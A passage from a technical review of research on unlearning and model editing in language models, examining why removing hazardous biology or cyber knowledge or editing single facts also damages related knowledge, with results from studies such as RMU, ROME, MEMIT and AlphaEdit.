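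They then tried to remove 100 randomly chosen facts. One method was gradient ascent. The other, task vectors, trains a copy of the model to overfit the forget facts and then subtracts a multiple of the resulting weight change from the original weights. Wu and colleagues ran each method at many strengths and traced how fast the model lost the forget facts and the retained facts. They summarised the curve as a score, where 0.5 means that both kinds of fact disappear equally fast, and higher is better. When they unlearned from one new sentence per fact, the scores were:

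| How the model learned the facts | Llama2-7B, gradient ascent | Llama2-7B, task vectors | Gemma2-2B, gradient ascent | Gemma2-2B, task vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate texts | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Interwoven paragraphs | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Paragraphs with one sentence per fact | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.59 |

When models had learned from interwoven paragraphs, removing a chosen fact also removed the person's other facts at almost the same rate. Giving each fact its own sentence restored most of the selectivity. In a further test, the forget set contained every fact about ten people, so no paragraph mixed facts to forget with facts to keep, and scores were between 0.55 and 0.57. The one exception to the general pattern was on questions and answers adapted from TOFU, where gradient ascent still scored 0.58 on Llama2-7B after training on mixed texts, compared with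 0.63 after training on separate ones.

The way a model learns a fact can determine how much damage removing it does. But Wu and colleagues did not measure the models' representations, so they are inferring that mixed texts lead to overlapping representations. They support this inference with earlier research in which models trained on reworded biographies stored all of a person's facts under the person's name. Their result matters for hazardous knowledge because research papers rarely describe the dangerous and harmless parts of a procedure in separate sentences. However, their models learned the facts in a short round of fine-tuning, and models might store facts learned in pretraining differently.

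Facts that appeared in training in three wordings were also harder to remove than facts that appeared in one. When only the retained facts had three wordings, Gemma2-2B's score under gradient ascent rose from 0.57 to 0.69, though Llama2-7B's stayed at 0.62. Whether a neighbouring fact survives may therefore depend on how firmly the model learned it as well as on how much it overlaps with the forget set, which makes a simple comparison between close and distant facts hard to interpret.

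#### Ordinary stories and random strings

*Memorization Sinks* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2025) uses two sets of memorised text that differ in how much they share with everything else the model knew. The researchers trained small models on short children's stories. In one version, 100 of the stories appeared 128 times each, so the model memorised them. In the other, the repeated stories had strings of random tokens attached, and the model memorised those strings. They then looked for the neurons responsible for the memorised text and switched them off.

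Removing the ordinary stories harmed the model's predictions on new stories more than removing the random strings did. One method for finding the neurons worked very well on the random strings but had trouble with the stories. This happens because a model memorises a normal sentence partly with the same mechanisms it uses to predict other normal sentences. Ghosal and colleagues also prove, for a simplified two-layer network, that ordinary training does not reach a solution that keeps the memorised content separate, even though such a solution exists. But random strings differ from stories in many ways besides this overlap, so the comparison is only suggestive.

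### Changing the model

In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) varied how entangled the model was while keeping the data and unlearning methods the same. They trained six language models, each with 254 million weights, on English Wikipedia. An automatic classifier sorted the articles by topic. The forget set was the biology articles, about 3.7 per cent of the text. Articles on medicine, chemistry, and the earth and environment formed an "adjacent" set, and the retain set contained the rest, such as history, geography and culture.

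They controlled entanglement with selective gradient masking, a training method that other researchers had designed for confining a subject to a small part of a network. Wybitul and colleagues set aside a biology subnetwork in each of the model's 16 blocks. It consisted of one of the 32 attention heads, which carry information between tokens, and 64 of the 4,096 hidden units in the feed-forward network. The method then treats each training text in one of three ways:

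1. For a biology article, the model makes its predictions as usual, but the method sets the gradient to zero for every weight outside the subnetwork. Only the subnetwork learns from the article.
2. For a random tenth of the other articles, the method switches the subnetwork off while the model makes its predictions. The rest of the model has to learn to manage without it, and the subnetwork learns nothing.
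3. For all remaining articles, the whole model trains normally.

The method's inventors remove the subject by deleting the subnetwork after training. Wybitul and colleagues left it in place because they wanted complete models that differed in entanglement. They trained six models, using masking for the last 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 per cent of training and ordinary training before that.

#### Did the masking separate biology from the rest?

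To check, the team averaged each text's final-layer activations into one vector and compared the clouds of points these vectors formed. They used Zhao and colleagues' entanglement score and two measures that depend on more than the clouds' centres and spreads. Maximum mean discrepancy maps the points into a space with many more dimensions and measures the distance between the two clouds' averages there, which also reflects differences in their shape. The sliced Wasserstein distance projects both clouds onto 512 random lines and measures how far the points of one would have to move along each line to match the other.

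By all three measures, biology moved away from the other subjects as the share of masked training grew. Most of the change came between 40 and 60 per cent, so the six models fell into a more entangled group and a less entangled one. Biology separated from the adjacent subjects about two thirds as much as from the retain set. The adjacent subjects and the retain set also moved apart, by three to four times less, even though the masking treated them alike. Wybitul and colleagues suspect that medical and chemical articles contain biology that the classifier did not label.

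#### What unlearning cost each model

The team then ran three unlearning methods on every model. Weighted gradient ascent combines ordinary training on the retain set with gradient ascent on biology, and gives more weight to tokens that the model predicts confidently. The weight is the token's probability raised to the power 0.1, so a token that becomes a hundred times less probable still keeps 63 per cent of its weight. Weight divergence regularisation trains on the retain set while pushing the model's weights as far as possible from their original values. The third method, RMU, scrambles the activations for the forget texts.

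A fair comparison requires equal forgetting. Wybitul and colleagues tried four to six settings of each method, with five random repeats, and compared the models at the point where the loss on biology had risen by 0.4. This corresponds to multiplying perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text, by about 1.5. They measured every change from the model's own starting point. Compared with the model that had no masking, the less entangled group suffered the following increases in loss:

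| Unlearning method | Retain set | Adjacent subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | About 4 times smaller | About 4 times smaller |
| Weight divergence regularisation | About 1.3 times smaller, with overlapping errors | Slightly smaller, with overlapping errors |
| RMU | About 4 times smaller | No clear difference |

Weighted gradient ascent gives the clearest result, because the models split into the same two groups by damage as they did by entanglement. The RMU result is less secure than its ratio makes it look, because the ratio compares two very small numbers. RMU did about a hundredth as much damage to the retain set as weight divergence regularisation, and little in any of the models. The model with 20 per cent masking also did about as well as the less entangled group. Weight divergence regularisation may have shown a weak effect because its objective contains no biology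 texts. It moves the weights in whatever directions the retain set allows, so the update formula does not directly apply to it.

The results for adjacent subjects matter more for hazardous knowledge because they come closest to measuring damage to related knowledge. None of the three methods trained on the articles about these subjects, so nothing protected them directly. Less entanglement clearly helped under only one of the methods. Wybitul and colleagues think the differences under RMU may have been too small to detect.

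#### What else the masking changed

Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that they could not alter entanglement by itself, because changing the training procedure may also have changed other properties of the models. One obvious candidate is where the subject is stored. Selective gradient masking is designed to concentrate a subject in a few units, which might make it easier to remove however entangled its representations are. Location and entanglement changed together as the share of masking grew, so their effects can't be separated using the matching groups of models.

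The six models may also have learned different amounts of biology. During masked training, biology articles could update only a small fraction of the weights, and the models started with different losses. A rise of 0.4 may therefore represent a larger share of one model's biology knowledge than of another's.

Even with these doubts, the experiment rules out explanations that the data studies could not. All six models used the same articles, so the less entangled ones did not have an easier forget set or better-known neighbours in the training data. The fourfold figure may not apply to virology, however, because the forget set was the whole of biology. The experiment did not test whether a model could lose knowledge of reverse genetics and keep introductory virology.

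#### Separate neurons for memorised text

Ghosal and colleagues found that restricting which weights a text can change does not always make the text removable without harming the model. They first tried a simpler form of gradient masking, in which repeated texts updated only one group of neurons and all other texts updated only the rest. The model learned more slowly and predicted new text worse than a normally trained one, and deleting the group that held the memorised texts made it worse still. Because the two groups had always run together, the general neurons had come to depend on the other group's output. Selective gradient masking guards against this by switching the subnetwork off during training on some texts.

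Their own method, also called memorization sinks, uses interference to keep memorised text separate. In the main experiment, 70 per cent of the neurons in each feed-forward layer were active for every text. The other 30 per cent formed a pool, and each text activated its own fixed selection from it. Training on other stories tends to overwrite the memorised details of one story stored in the shared neurons before that story is repeated. The pool neurons are active for fewer texts, so less of what is stored in them is overwritten. Over many repetitions, the memorised wording collects in the pool, while the shared neurons retain what is useful for stories in general.

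Deleting the pool raised the loss on the repeated stories from nearly zero to about two thirds of the loss of a model that had never memorised them. The model still predicted new stories about as well as a normally trained one. In larger models, with 360 million and 1.7 billion weights, the deletion closed at least half of the gap between the losses on repeated and new texts. The method still worked when 10 per cent of the labels that determine which neurons a text uses were wrong, but it worked much less well when half of them were.

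This is good evidence that memorised text can be stored apart from general ability and then removed with little collateral damage. But it concerns exact wording rather than knowledge, and a dangerous biological procedure can be worded in many ways. Ghosal and colleagues suggest assigning neurons by topic instead but did not test this. A developer would also have to label the hazardous texts before training, and could then leave them out altogether.

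### Changing the algorithm

Most developers have a normally trained model, so they can change only the unlearning algorithm. If two algorithms remove the hazardous knowledge equally well and the one that avoids shared directions does less damage, then changing those directions probably caused some of the damage. But a new algorithm usually differs from the old ones in several ways, so the difference in damage may have another cause.

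#### Projecting out what the facts have in common

Sondej and Yang report a figure of 84 per cent for the effect of unlearning France's capital on Spain's. This is the cosine between the weight updates for the two facts, so it estimates the effect of a small step, not how often the model later got Madrid wrong. For more distant facts, such as that diamond contains carbon, the figure was around 8 per cent. In a small Llama model, it was only 16 per cent for the Paris fact stated in Russian. By this measure, unlearning the English sentence about Paris would have far more effect on the English sentence about Madrid than on the Russian one about Paris.

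Their method tries to remove the shared part of each update before applying it. For every feed-forward network, they collect the incoming activations over the forget set and calculate the average. They then find the principal components, which are the perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most. Sondej and Yang assume that anything common to many texts is unlikely to be specific to a hazardous fact. With $\hat m$ for the direction of the average and $v_1, \dots, v_k$ for the leading components, they replace each activation vector $a$ by

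$$a' = a - (a \cdot \hat m)\,\hat m, \qquad a_{\text{pure}} = a' - \sum_{i=1}^{k} (a' \cdot v_i)\,v_i.$$

They treat the outgoing gradients the same way and multiply the two purified vectors to get the weight update. They chose 24 components for the activations and 36 for the gradients, although any number between 12 and 48 worked about as well.

A small test on capitals shows why they work on activations and gradients instead of individual weights. They used a third fact, that Rome is the capital of Italy, to find the parts of the update likely to do harm, and filtered them out. Filtering whole rows and columns of the weight matrix, which amounts to removing particular activations and gradients, reduced the effect on the Madrid fact from 33 to 5 per cent of the effect on a reworded Paris fact. Filtering single weights missed much of the harm, because the harmful weights for Rome and Madrid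 were not exactly the same.

Sondej and Yang describe their method for removing hazardous knowledge as disrupting Llama-3.1-8B's general performance 30 times less than earlier methods. This figure comes from the limits they set on how far the loss on WikiText's Wikipedia articles could rise, which were 0.1 per cent for their own method and 3 per cent for the earlier ones. They allowed the earlier methods more because those methods lowered accuracy on WMDP by at most one point within the 0.1 per cent limit. It is fair to conclude that the new method removed much more hazardous knowledge within a far smaller allowance. But the limits applied to general encyclopaedia text, and although the team trained on harmless biology to protect it, they did not report how much neighbouring biology the model lost.

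#### Where ordinary methods make their changes

*RepSelect* (Sondej, Yang and Mahdi, 2026) examined the components of Llama-3.1-8B's activations on hazardous biology by translating their directions into the words they favour. The strongest directions corresponded to general terms such as "virus" and "outbreaks", and to common words such as "the". The weaker ones responded to specialised content, such as a particular technique in reverse genetics. The 50 strongest directions for the forget set also accounted for 36 per cent of the variation in harmless biology texts.

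The team then measured what share of each method's weight change along all the analysed directions fell along those 50. The share was 33 to 41 per cent for earlier unlearning methods and about 6 per cent for RepSelect. RepSelect shrinks the update along the strongest directions instead of removing it. It multiplies the update along direction $i$ by $\lambda_{\min}/\lambda_i$, where $\lambda_i$ is the strength of direction $i$ in the accumulated weight gradient and $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest strength among the 512 leading directions. A direction 20 times as strong as the weakest one keeps 5 per cent of its update.

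This time, Sondej and colleagues limited all methods to the same maximum change in the model's output probabilities on WikiText. Within that limit, RepSelect removed more hazardous biology knowledge than NPO and RMU, and the removal held up better against further training. MMLU scores stayed within 1 to 2 per cent of the original. The most useful comparison for the question of cause is a version of RepSelect without the weakening step. It could not unlearn within the limit, so the improvement depended on avoiding the strong directions.

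Calling these strong directions "shared" is slightly misleading. Hazardous texts varied about four times as much as harmless ones along the strongest directions, but only about 1.3 times as much along the weakest, so the strong directions were more typical of the forget set relative to harmless text. Changing them does damage because harmless text also uses them heavily in absolute terms. In later tests, a variant that took its directions from the retain set worked better, which is expected if the damage depends on how much harmless text relies on a direction.

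Both studies measured disruption mainly on general text and a broad exam. They support the idea that updates along common directions damage general ability. They provide much less evidence about damage to harmless virology knowledge, which may share some of the specialised directions along which these methods still allow updates.

#### Testing the nearest neighbours

Citalamangalam Kumaran, Parakkal Unni and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity-Aware Machine Unlearning*, measured damage to the nearest neighbours, though only in an image classifier. They removed 5,000 randomly chosen CIFAR-10 pictures from a network trained on 40,000. An earlier method finds the neurons most important to the forget set, resets their weights and retrains them on the retained pictures. Their method first subtracts each weight's importance to the retain set, so it tends to spare neurons important to both sets.

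For every forgotten picture, the team found the retained picture of the same class with the most similar representation, which gave a test set of 4,575 close neighbours. A retrained model's accuracy on these neighbours was 0.31 percentage points higher than the earlier method's and 0.04 points higher than that of the best version of the new method. This improvement over the earlier method is in the predicted direction but amounts to about 12 pictures. Four of the ten versions the team tried did worse on the neighbours than the earlier method, and two others did well only because they forgot too little.

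The earlier method also did less damage to the close neighbours than to the retain set as a whole, where the gap was 0.49 points. The overlap account predicts the opposite. Citalamangalam Kumaran and colleagues suggest that pictures with close neighbours are typical of their class, so the network can recover them more easily than unusual pictures when it retrains on the retain set. If so, overlap may determine what an update initially damages, but the lasting damage depends on what the network recovers during retraining.

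In *Towards Mitigating Excessive Forgetting in LLM Unlearning via Entanglement-Guidance with Proxy Constraint*, Liu, Lou and colleagues (2025) push harder on forget texts that are entangled with retained knowledge, although going gently on them might seem more natural. They argue that the model has memorised these texts more strongly, so applying equal effort to every text makes it forget the others too much. On TOFU, their method came closer to a retrained model than standard methods did, without a loss of general usefulness. The method also limits how far the loss on each forget text can rise, so the weighting may not explain all of the improvement. Still, the result is a reason not to infer the effect of entanglement from the success of an algorithm designed around it.

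### Overlap within the forget set

Facts in the forget set can also interfere with each other. Shah, Hu and Le (2025), in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, studied this in four language models with 2.7 to 13 billion parameters. They removed knowledge of the Harry Potter novels in one set of experiments and of United States senators from 2000 to 2010 in another. For each subject, they built a network linking people, places and events that appeared together in the source texts.

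They scored each question's connectedness by the names it contains. Each mention of a central figure counts as 1. Any other name also starts at 1, but its value is multiplied by 0.85 for each link between it and the nearest central figure. A question that names one central figure and one place two links away scores $1 + 0.85^2$, or about 1.72.

Before unlearning, the models answered well-connected questions correctly more often, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.51. One unlearning method, which retrains the model to continue the forget texts with generic wording, weakened the correlation to between 0.16 and 0.33. The other method combines gradient ascent with a penalty for changing the model's output on a retain set. It made the correlation negative in all eight combinations of model and subject, between −0.14 and −0.25, so the best-connected facts were somewhat less likely to survive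 than the others.

Shah and colleagues attribute the reversal to catastrophic interference. A well-connected fact shares weights with many other facts in the forget set, so gradient ascent on each of those facts damages it again. This agrees with the update formula, in which overlaps that point the same way add up over many updates. If the method had only made the model more likely to refuse to answer, the correlation would probably have shrunk towards zero rather than changed sign.

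They also tried to show that connectedness affects forgetting by rewriting questions to name more people or events without changing what was asked. After gradient ascent, this reduced correct answers from 13 to 4 per cent, while after the other method it raised them from 11 to 69 per cent. But rewriting a question does not change how the model stores the answer, and the added names give the model more clues. Questions in an authoritative tone had the highest average connectedness, yet after gradient ascent all the models answered them correctly more often than the plain versions. The link between connectedness and forgetting is therefore less settled than the consistent correlations suggest.

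Shah and colleagues also used the network of names as a stand-in for the model's representations, which they did not measure. The developer wanted to remove every fact in the comparison, so heavier losses among well-connected facts count as successful forgetting. Neighbouring facts outside the forget set may share the same weights and be damaged in the same way, but these experiments did not test them.

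## Why does editing single facts damage other knowledge?

Model editing makes a small change to a model's weights to alter one fact or a few, for example when a country elects a new president. Because the target is narrow, wider damage is easier to trace than when a developer removes a whole subject. The best-known editing methods also calculate the weight change with an explicit formula, so researchers can work out how it affects any other fact that uses the same weights.

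### A layer as a store of keys and values

The feed-forward network in each block of a language model has two weight matrices. The first, followed by a simple nonlinear function, turns a token's activations into a longer vector $k$. The second, $W$, turns that vector into the output $v = Wk$. Locate-and-edit methods treat $k$ as a key and $v$ as the value stored under it. When a model reads "The Eiffel Tower is in", the tower's name produces the key, and the value carries facts about it, such as the tower's location.

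Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced the method ROME (rank-one model editing) in 2022. It works in three steps:

1. Find the layers that matter most for recalling facts. These are usually a few feed-forward networks in the middle of the model.
2. Take the key $k_e$ that the subject's name produces there, and search for a value $v_e$ that makes the model give the new answer.
3. Change $W$ so that it returns $v_e$ for $k_e$, while disturbing the values of existing keys as little as possible.

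The last step has an exact solution. If the columns of $K$ are the existing keys and $C = KK^\top$, the new matrix is

$$\hat W = W + \frac{(v_e - Wk_e)\,(C^{-1}k_e)^\top}{k_e^\top C^{-1} k_e}.$$

MEMIT, from the same team, writes thousands of facts at once and spreads the change over several layers. It minimises a weighted sum of the error on the new facts and the disturbance to the old keys, so the new values need not be exact.

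### How the change reaches another fact

Let $\delta = v_e - Wk_e$ be the change that the edit makes to its own value. Multiplying the new matrix by another fact's key $k_j$ shows that this fact's value changes by $p\,\delta$, where

$$p(k_e, k_j) = \frac{k_e^\top C^{-1} k_j}{k_e^\top C^{-1} k_e}.$$

For the edited key, $p$ is 1. A fact with $p = 0.3$ receives 30 per cent of the same change, even if it is unrelated to the edit. Whether the change makes the model's answer about that fact wrong depends on how sensitive the answer is to a shift in the direction $\delta$, just as the effect of a gradient step depends on the outgoing gradients.

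Multiplying by $C^{-1}$ makes the formula measure overlap after whitening, which rescales a set of vectors so that they vary equally in all directions. Whitening shrinks the directions in which most keys have large components and stretches those in which few do, so two keys overlap strongly only if they share a component that few other keys have.

Suppose keys have only two components, one common and one rare, and $C$ has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The edited key is $(3, 1)$ and the other fact's key is $(3, 0)$. Without whitening, the overlap would be 9/10, so the other fact would receive 90 per cent of the change. With whitening, the overlap is 0.09/1.09, or about 8 per cent. ROME therefore has some built-in protection against damage through common directions, like the unlearning methods that project out or weaken those directions.

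### The overlap in real models

*Knowledge in Superposition* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2024) extended the formula to $n$ successive edits. The total change to the value of another fact $j$ is the sum of $p(k_i, k_j)\,\delta_i$ over all the edits. If all whitened keys were perpendicular, every $p$ would be zero and a developer could keep editing without damaging other facts.

The values of $p$ for all pairs among 128 subjects clustered sharply around zero in every layer of 11 models from the GPT-2, GPT-J, Pythia and Llama families, but a few were much larger. Within a family, the cluster was generally tighter in larger models. An edit should therefore have little effect on most facts but a strong effect on a few.

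Some of the large values came from surprising pairs. In the first layer of four models, $p$ was above 0.95 for the Russian writers Vladimir Mayakovsky and Vladimir Bukovsky. An edit there that changed Mayakovsky's native language to French would also change Bukovsky's. In GPT-J, "Windows 8.1" and "Mac OS X 10.1" had a value of 1.00. Hu and colleagues attribute such values to related knowledge, but the names in both pairs also end alike. Editing methods usually take the key from the last token of a name, and the first layer has combined little context, so the overlap may largely reflect spelling. These methods also usually change later layers rather than the first.

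Hu and colleagues conclude that superposition, the storing of more features than there are dimensions, is the fundamental reason long runs of edits fail. Their derivation shows that superposition can cause interference, but they infer the link to actual failures and do not test whether the facts that overlap most are the ones that models lose. They also argue that interference grows in proportion to the number of edits, which holds only if the contributions point in the same direction. *Perturbation-Restrained Sequential Model Editing* (2024) reports that larger models generally lost more of their general abilities after the same number of edits, the opposite of what one would expect if larger models store facts with less overlap.

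### Decline over many edits, and collapse after one

*Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models* (Gu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) tested four editing methods on three models, using eight tasks unrelated to the edits, including arithmetic reasoning, summarisation and sentiment analysis. Performance fluctuated but tended to fall as edits accumulated. Editing more facts in a single batch also usually did more harm.

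A single edit with a method called KN reduced the scores of LLaMA-1, a model with 7 billion weights, to nearly zero on all eight tasks. KN finds the neurons that seem most responsible for a fact and changes their weights directly. The edit altered less than 1 per cent of the model's weights, so changing few weights can still do severe damage. Unlike ROME, KN has no term that protects other keys.

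A single ROME edit can also break a model. *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) reports that when ROME inserted into GPT-J the fact that Elon Musk had acquired Twitter, the model began to write nonsense and did little better than guessing on three standard tests. Another edit changed the maker of a product called Motion from Apple to Microsoft in GPT-2 XL, and raised the model's perplexity on ordinary text to 6,275. ROME caused such collapses in all three models studied, but only for some facts in CounterFact, a benchmark of deliberately false edits, and for none in ZsRE, a question-answering benchmark. When the team applied the difficult edits one after another, nearly every combination of method and model collapsed within dozens of edits.

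Damage this general may come from the size of the update, since overlap with a few related facts can't easily explain it. In ROME's formula, halving the length of the edited key while keeping $\delta$ the same doubles the weight change, and doubles $p$ for every other fact. An edit with an unusually short key could therefore disturb the whole model, including facts that overlap with it only slightly.

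Long runs of edits may have a similar problem. *Perturbation-Restrained Sequential Model Editing* tracked the condition number of the edited matrix, which is the ratio between the most and the least that the matrix can stretch a vector. A high condition number means a small disturbance to the input can change the output a lot. The condition number rose substantially as edits accumulated, and each new edit then did more harm than earlier ones. Limiting this growth kept a model edited 100 times with MEMIT close to its original performance on other tasks.

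### Null-space editing as a test of overlap

If overlapping keys cause the damage, an update that avoids the directions of existing keys should prevent it. *AlphaEdit* (2024) uses this idea. It collects keys $K_0$ from a sample of text and finds their null space, which contains the directions perpendicular to all of them. It then uses a projection matrix $P$ to remove everything outside the null space from the update. For each key $k$ in $K_0$, $Pk = 0$, so its value changes by $\Delta W P k = 0$, however large the update is.

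Suppose that all preserved keys lie along $(1, 0)$ and the edited key is $(3, 1)$. To leave the preserved keys unaffected, the update can use only the second component. It must then be about three times as large as the smallest unrestricted update that would give the edited key its new value. If the edited key were $(3, 0)$, no permitted update could change its value. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) also notes that projection can weaken an edit whose key lies largely in crowded directions.

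After 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B with AlphaEdit, the neighbourhood score, which measures whether facts about similar subjects survive, fell from 89.5 to 67.9 per cent, even though the method should in theory leave preserved knowledge undisturbed. AlphaEdit still protected these facts considerably better than MEMIT, which scored 51.6 per cent. With AlphaEdit, performance on general language tasks held steady up to 3,000 edits.

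Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, confirmed the scores at 2,000 edits and then continued to 10,000. An edit counts as successful if the model finds the new answer more probable than the old one, so a broken model would score around 50 per cent:

| Edits to Llama-3-8B | Successful edits (%) | Neighbourhood score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.8 | 89.5 |
| 2,000 | 99.3 | 69.0 |
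| 5,000 | 49.0 | 49.5 |
| 10,000 | 69.4 | 52.9 |

The model's score on MMLU, a broad academic exam, fell from about 0.6 to near 0.1 by 10,000 edits. The partial recovery in the table is hard to explain. GPT-J's success rate also fell to 48 per cent at 5,000 edits and then returned to 98, and Suresh and Hariharan could not rule out an error in the evaluation. The method barely worked on two newer models, Phi-3 and Gemma-2. Suresh and Hariharan suggest that Gemma-2's extra normalisation step after the feed-forward network rescales the change, which the formula does not account for.

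#### Why the protection wears off

The null space that AlphaEdit uses is only approximate. Liu, Liu and Li (2026) explain in *BetaEdit* that the sampled keys normally extend at least slightly in every direction, so no direction is perpendicular to all of them. AlphaEdit therefore treats directions in which the keys extend very little as empty. Each edit slightly changes the preserved values, and over 2,000 edits the total change grew, often becoming larger than MEMIT's.

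In their tests, which applied one edit at a time, AlphaEdit succeeded on 97 per cent of CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B after 300 edits but on none after 5,000. On GPT-J it still succeeded on 96 per cent after 5,000, so the sudden drop in the reproduction looks more like an artefact. A version of MEMIT that also protected earlier edits succeeded on 87 per cent of the Llama edits after 5,000, so AlphaEdit's projection did not always work better.

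BetaEdit restores a penalty for disturbing the preserved keys and periodically adds the keys of earlier edits to the protected set. After 10,000 edits to Llama-3-8B, 73 per cent of the edits still worked and the model scored 57 on MMLU, but correct answers on neighbouring facts had fallen from 22 to 10 per cent. A model can therefore keep most of its general ability while losing over half of what it knew about neighbouring facts.

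*FisherEdit* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) questions whether AlphaEdit's projection has much effect. With the usual settings, it removes only a few dozen directions from the update and leaves the rest almost unchanged. Switching it off on Llama-3-8B made little difference to edit success or to the neighbourhood score. Another term in AlphaEdit's objective, a penalty on the size of the update, mattered much more, and performance collapsed when that penalty was very weak.

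They also strengthened the projection to remove more directions. The neighbourhood score rose, but edits succeeded less often and carried over less well to paraphrases. This agrees with the overlap account, because the edited facts and their neighbours evidently share some of those directions, so removing them protects the neighbours but weakens the edits. AlphaEdit in its usual form is a weak test of this account because it hardly removes the overlap.

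FisherEdit, their proposed alternative, adapts elastic weight consolidation, a 2017 remedy for catastrophic interference. It penalises changes to each weight according to its average squared gradient on a sample of other material, so that sensitive weights move less. After 1,000 edits to Llama-3-8B, the neighbourhood score was 75.7 per cent, compared with 73.3 for AlphaEdit and 72.2 when the penalty treated all weights equally. Most of the protection came from keeping the update small, and adjusting the penalty for each weight's sensitivity added 3.5 points.

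#### The same edits with more overlapping keys

The clearest evidence for overlap comes from an experiment that Liu and colleagues report as a limitation of BetaEdit. Editors normally take the key from the subject's name, which differs from one edit to the next. The team instead took it from the last token of the prompt, often a common word such as "is", which many prompts share. On Llama-3-8B, with protection for earlier edits in both cases, the results were:

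| Source of the key | Edits | Successful edits (%) | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject's name | 300 | 96.8 | 60.1 |
| Last token of the prompt | 300 | 54.7 | 49.5 |
| Subject's name | 2,000 | 95.6 | 59.8 |
| Last token of the prompt | 2,000 | 0.0 | 10.0 |

The benchmark, the model and the number of edits were the same, so neither the difficulty of the facts nor the number of edits can explain the difference. Moving the key may also have put the edit in a place where the model does not normally recall facts, which would make each edit harder to write. But the same pattern appeared in Qwen3 and GPT-J, and the formula predicts greater interference among shared keys.

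### Some related facts ought to change

Some changes outside the edited fact are correct. If an edit makes Leonardo DiCaprio a Syrian citizen, the currency of his country of citizenship should become the Syrian pound. Researchers call such consequences ripple effects. An editing method that changed only the citizenship fact would leave the model with contradictory information, so the goal should not be to prevent every other change.

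RippleEdits, a 2023 benchmark by Roi Cohen and colleagues, tests whether an edit changes related facts that should change and preserves those that should not. Four of its six tasks cover facts that should change, such as logical consequences of the edit, conclusions that combine it with another fact, and questions that use another name for the subject. The other two cover facts that should stay the same. Editing methods do poorly on the related facts that should change. In *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024) report that direct edits typically succeed over 90 per cent of the time, but that editing methods struggle to exceed 50 per cent on ripple effects, even on the benchmark's simplest task.

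They asked whether gradients could predict which related facts would change. For a question $q_x$ with the original answer $a_x$, and a related question $q_y$ with the answer $a_y$, they calculate

$$\text{GradSim}(x, y) = \cos\big(\nabla_\theta P_\theta(a_x \mid q_x),\ \nabla_\theta P_\theta(a_y \mid q_y)\big).$$

The dot product of two facts' gradients governs how a single gradient step on one fact affects the other. Dividing it by the product of the gradients' lengths gives their cosine similarity. Across ROME and MEMIT edits to GPT-2 XL and Llama-2-7B, this similarity correlated with success on the four tasks where facts should change, with a coefficient of up to 0.85.

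Qin and colleagues found no significant correlation between GradSim and the change in the model's answers on facts that should have stayed the same, which is where collateral damage would appear. This may be partly because GradSim uses the gradient of the original answer, even though the edit pushes the model towards a new one. The facts in these two tasks are also logically independent of the edit, so their similarities may have varied too little for a correlation to appear. Even so, a measure that predicts how well an edit spreads to the facts it should change may not predict damage to other facts.

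GradSim also measures how similarly a model stores two facts, which can differ from how similar their meanings are. After the edit changed DiCaprio's citizenship to Syria, models also completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria", because the original and negated sentences have very similar gradients. Models also tended to answer "Syria" when asked what language he speaks. For that question, the gradient for "Syria" was more similar to the edited fact's gradient than the gradient for "Arabic" was. Gradient similarity between English and Chinese was mostly near zero, and edits in one language rarely carried over to the other. Sondej and Yang found much the same for English and Russian.

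*Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) compared how wanted and unwanted changes spread to other facts under five editing methods. Unwanted changes were more common when the key of a fact to be preserved was closer to the edited key. Wanted changes were most common at moderate closeness, and very close keys could hinder them when the related facts needed different new answers. Gradient similarity, a measure of how strongly facts moved together in the weights, was related to wanted spread for most methods, but less so to unwanted spread. This roughly agrees with Qin and colleagues' findings. These are correlations across naturally occurring facts, but they suggest key overlap may be a better guide to damage than gradient similarity.

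### From one fact to a whole subject

An edit changes the value for one key, usually a name that few other facts share. A forget set on virology produces many thousands of keys, and harmless virology uses many of the same directions. Projecting the update away from harmless keys could therefore remove much of the intended change, as it did to edits when Yang, Fu and colleagues strengthened the projection. Hazardous knowledge also includes procedures, which often have no single name to serve as a distinctive key. Unlearning them may resemble editing with the last token of the prompt, which ruined the model within 2,000 edits.

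An edit also supplies a replacement answer, which determines how far the output has to move before the update stops. Gradient ascent has no such end point. RMU has one, but it pushes every hazardous token towards the same vector, so its changes are more likely to add up in a neighbouring fact than edits towards many different answers. The same amount of overlap could therefore do more damage to harmless virology in unlearning than in editing.

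In a run of edits, interference among the targets erases earlier corrections, so BetaEdit protects the keys of those corrections. In unlearning, however, the same interference helps to remove the forget set.

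## How far does the damage spread when biological or cyber knowledge is removed?

After editing a single fact, researchers can check the facts around it one by one. Removing hazardous knowledge of biology or cybersecurity can damage much of a field, so they usually look for damage with a broad exam. But the average score hardly changes when a model loses its knowledge of one or two subjects.

### Scores by subject after RMU

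The first results on the WMDP benchmark show the problem well. In 2024 Li and colleagues used RMU, their method of scrambling a model's activations on hazardous text, to remove biology and cybersecurity knowledge from three open-weight models. They tested the models on WMDP and on the 57 subjects of the MMLU exam. The percentages of correct answers before and after were:

| Test | Zephyr-7B | Yi-34B | Mixtral-8x7B |
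|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 63.7 → 31.2 | 75.3 → 30.7 | 74.8 → 34.0 |
| WMDP cybersecurity | 44.0 → 28.2 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 |
| MMLU, all subjects | 58.1 → 57.1 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 68.2 → 67.1 |
| MMLU virology | 52.4 → 25.9 | 57.2 → 22.3 | 50.0 → 34.3 |
| MMLU college biology | 68.1 → 63.2 | 88.9 → 84.0 | 82.6 → 81.3 |
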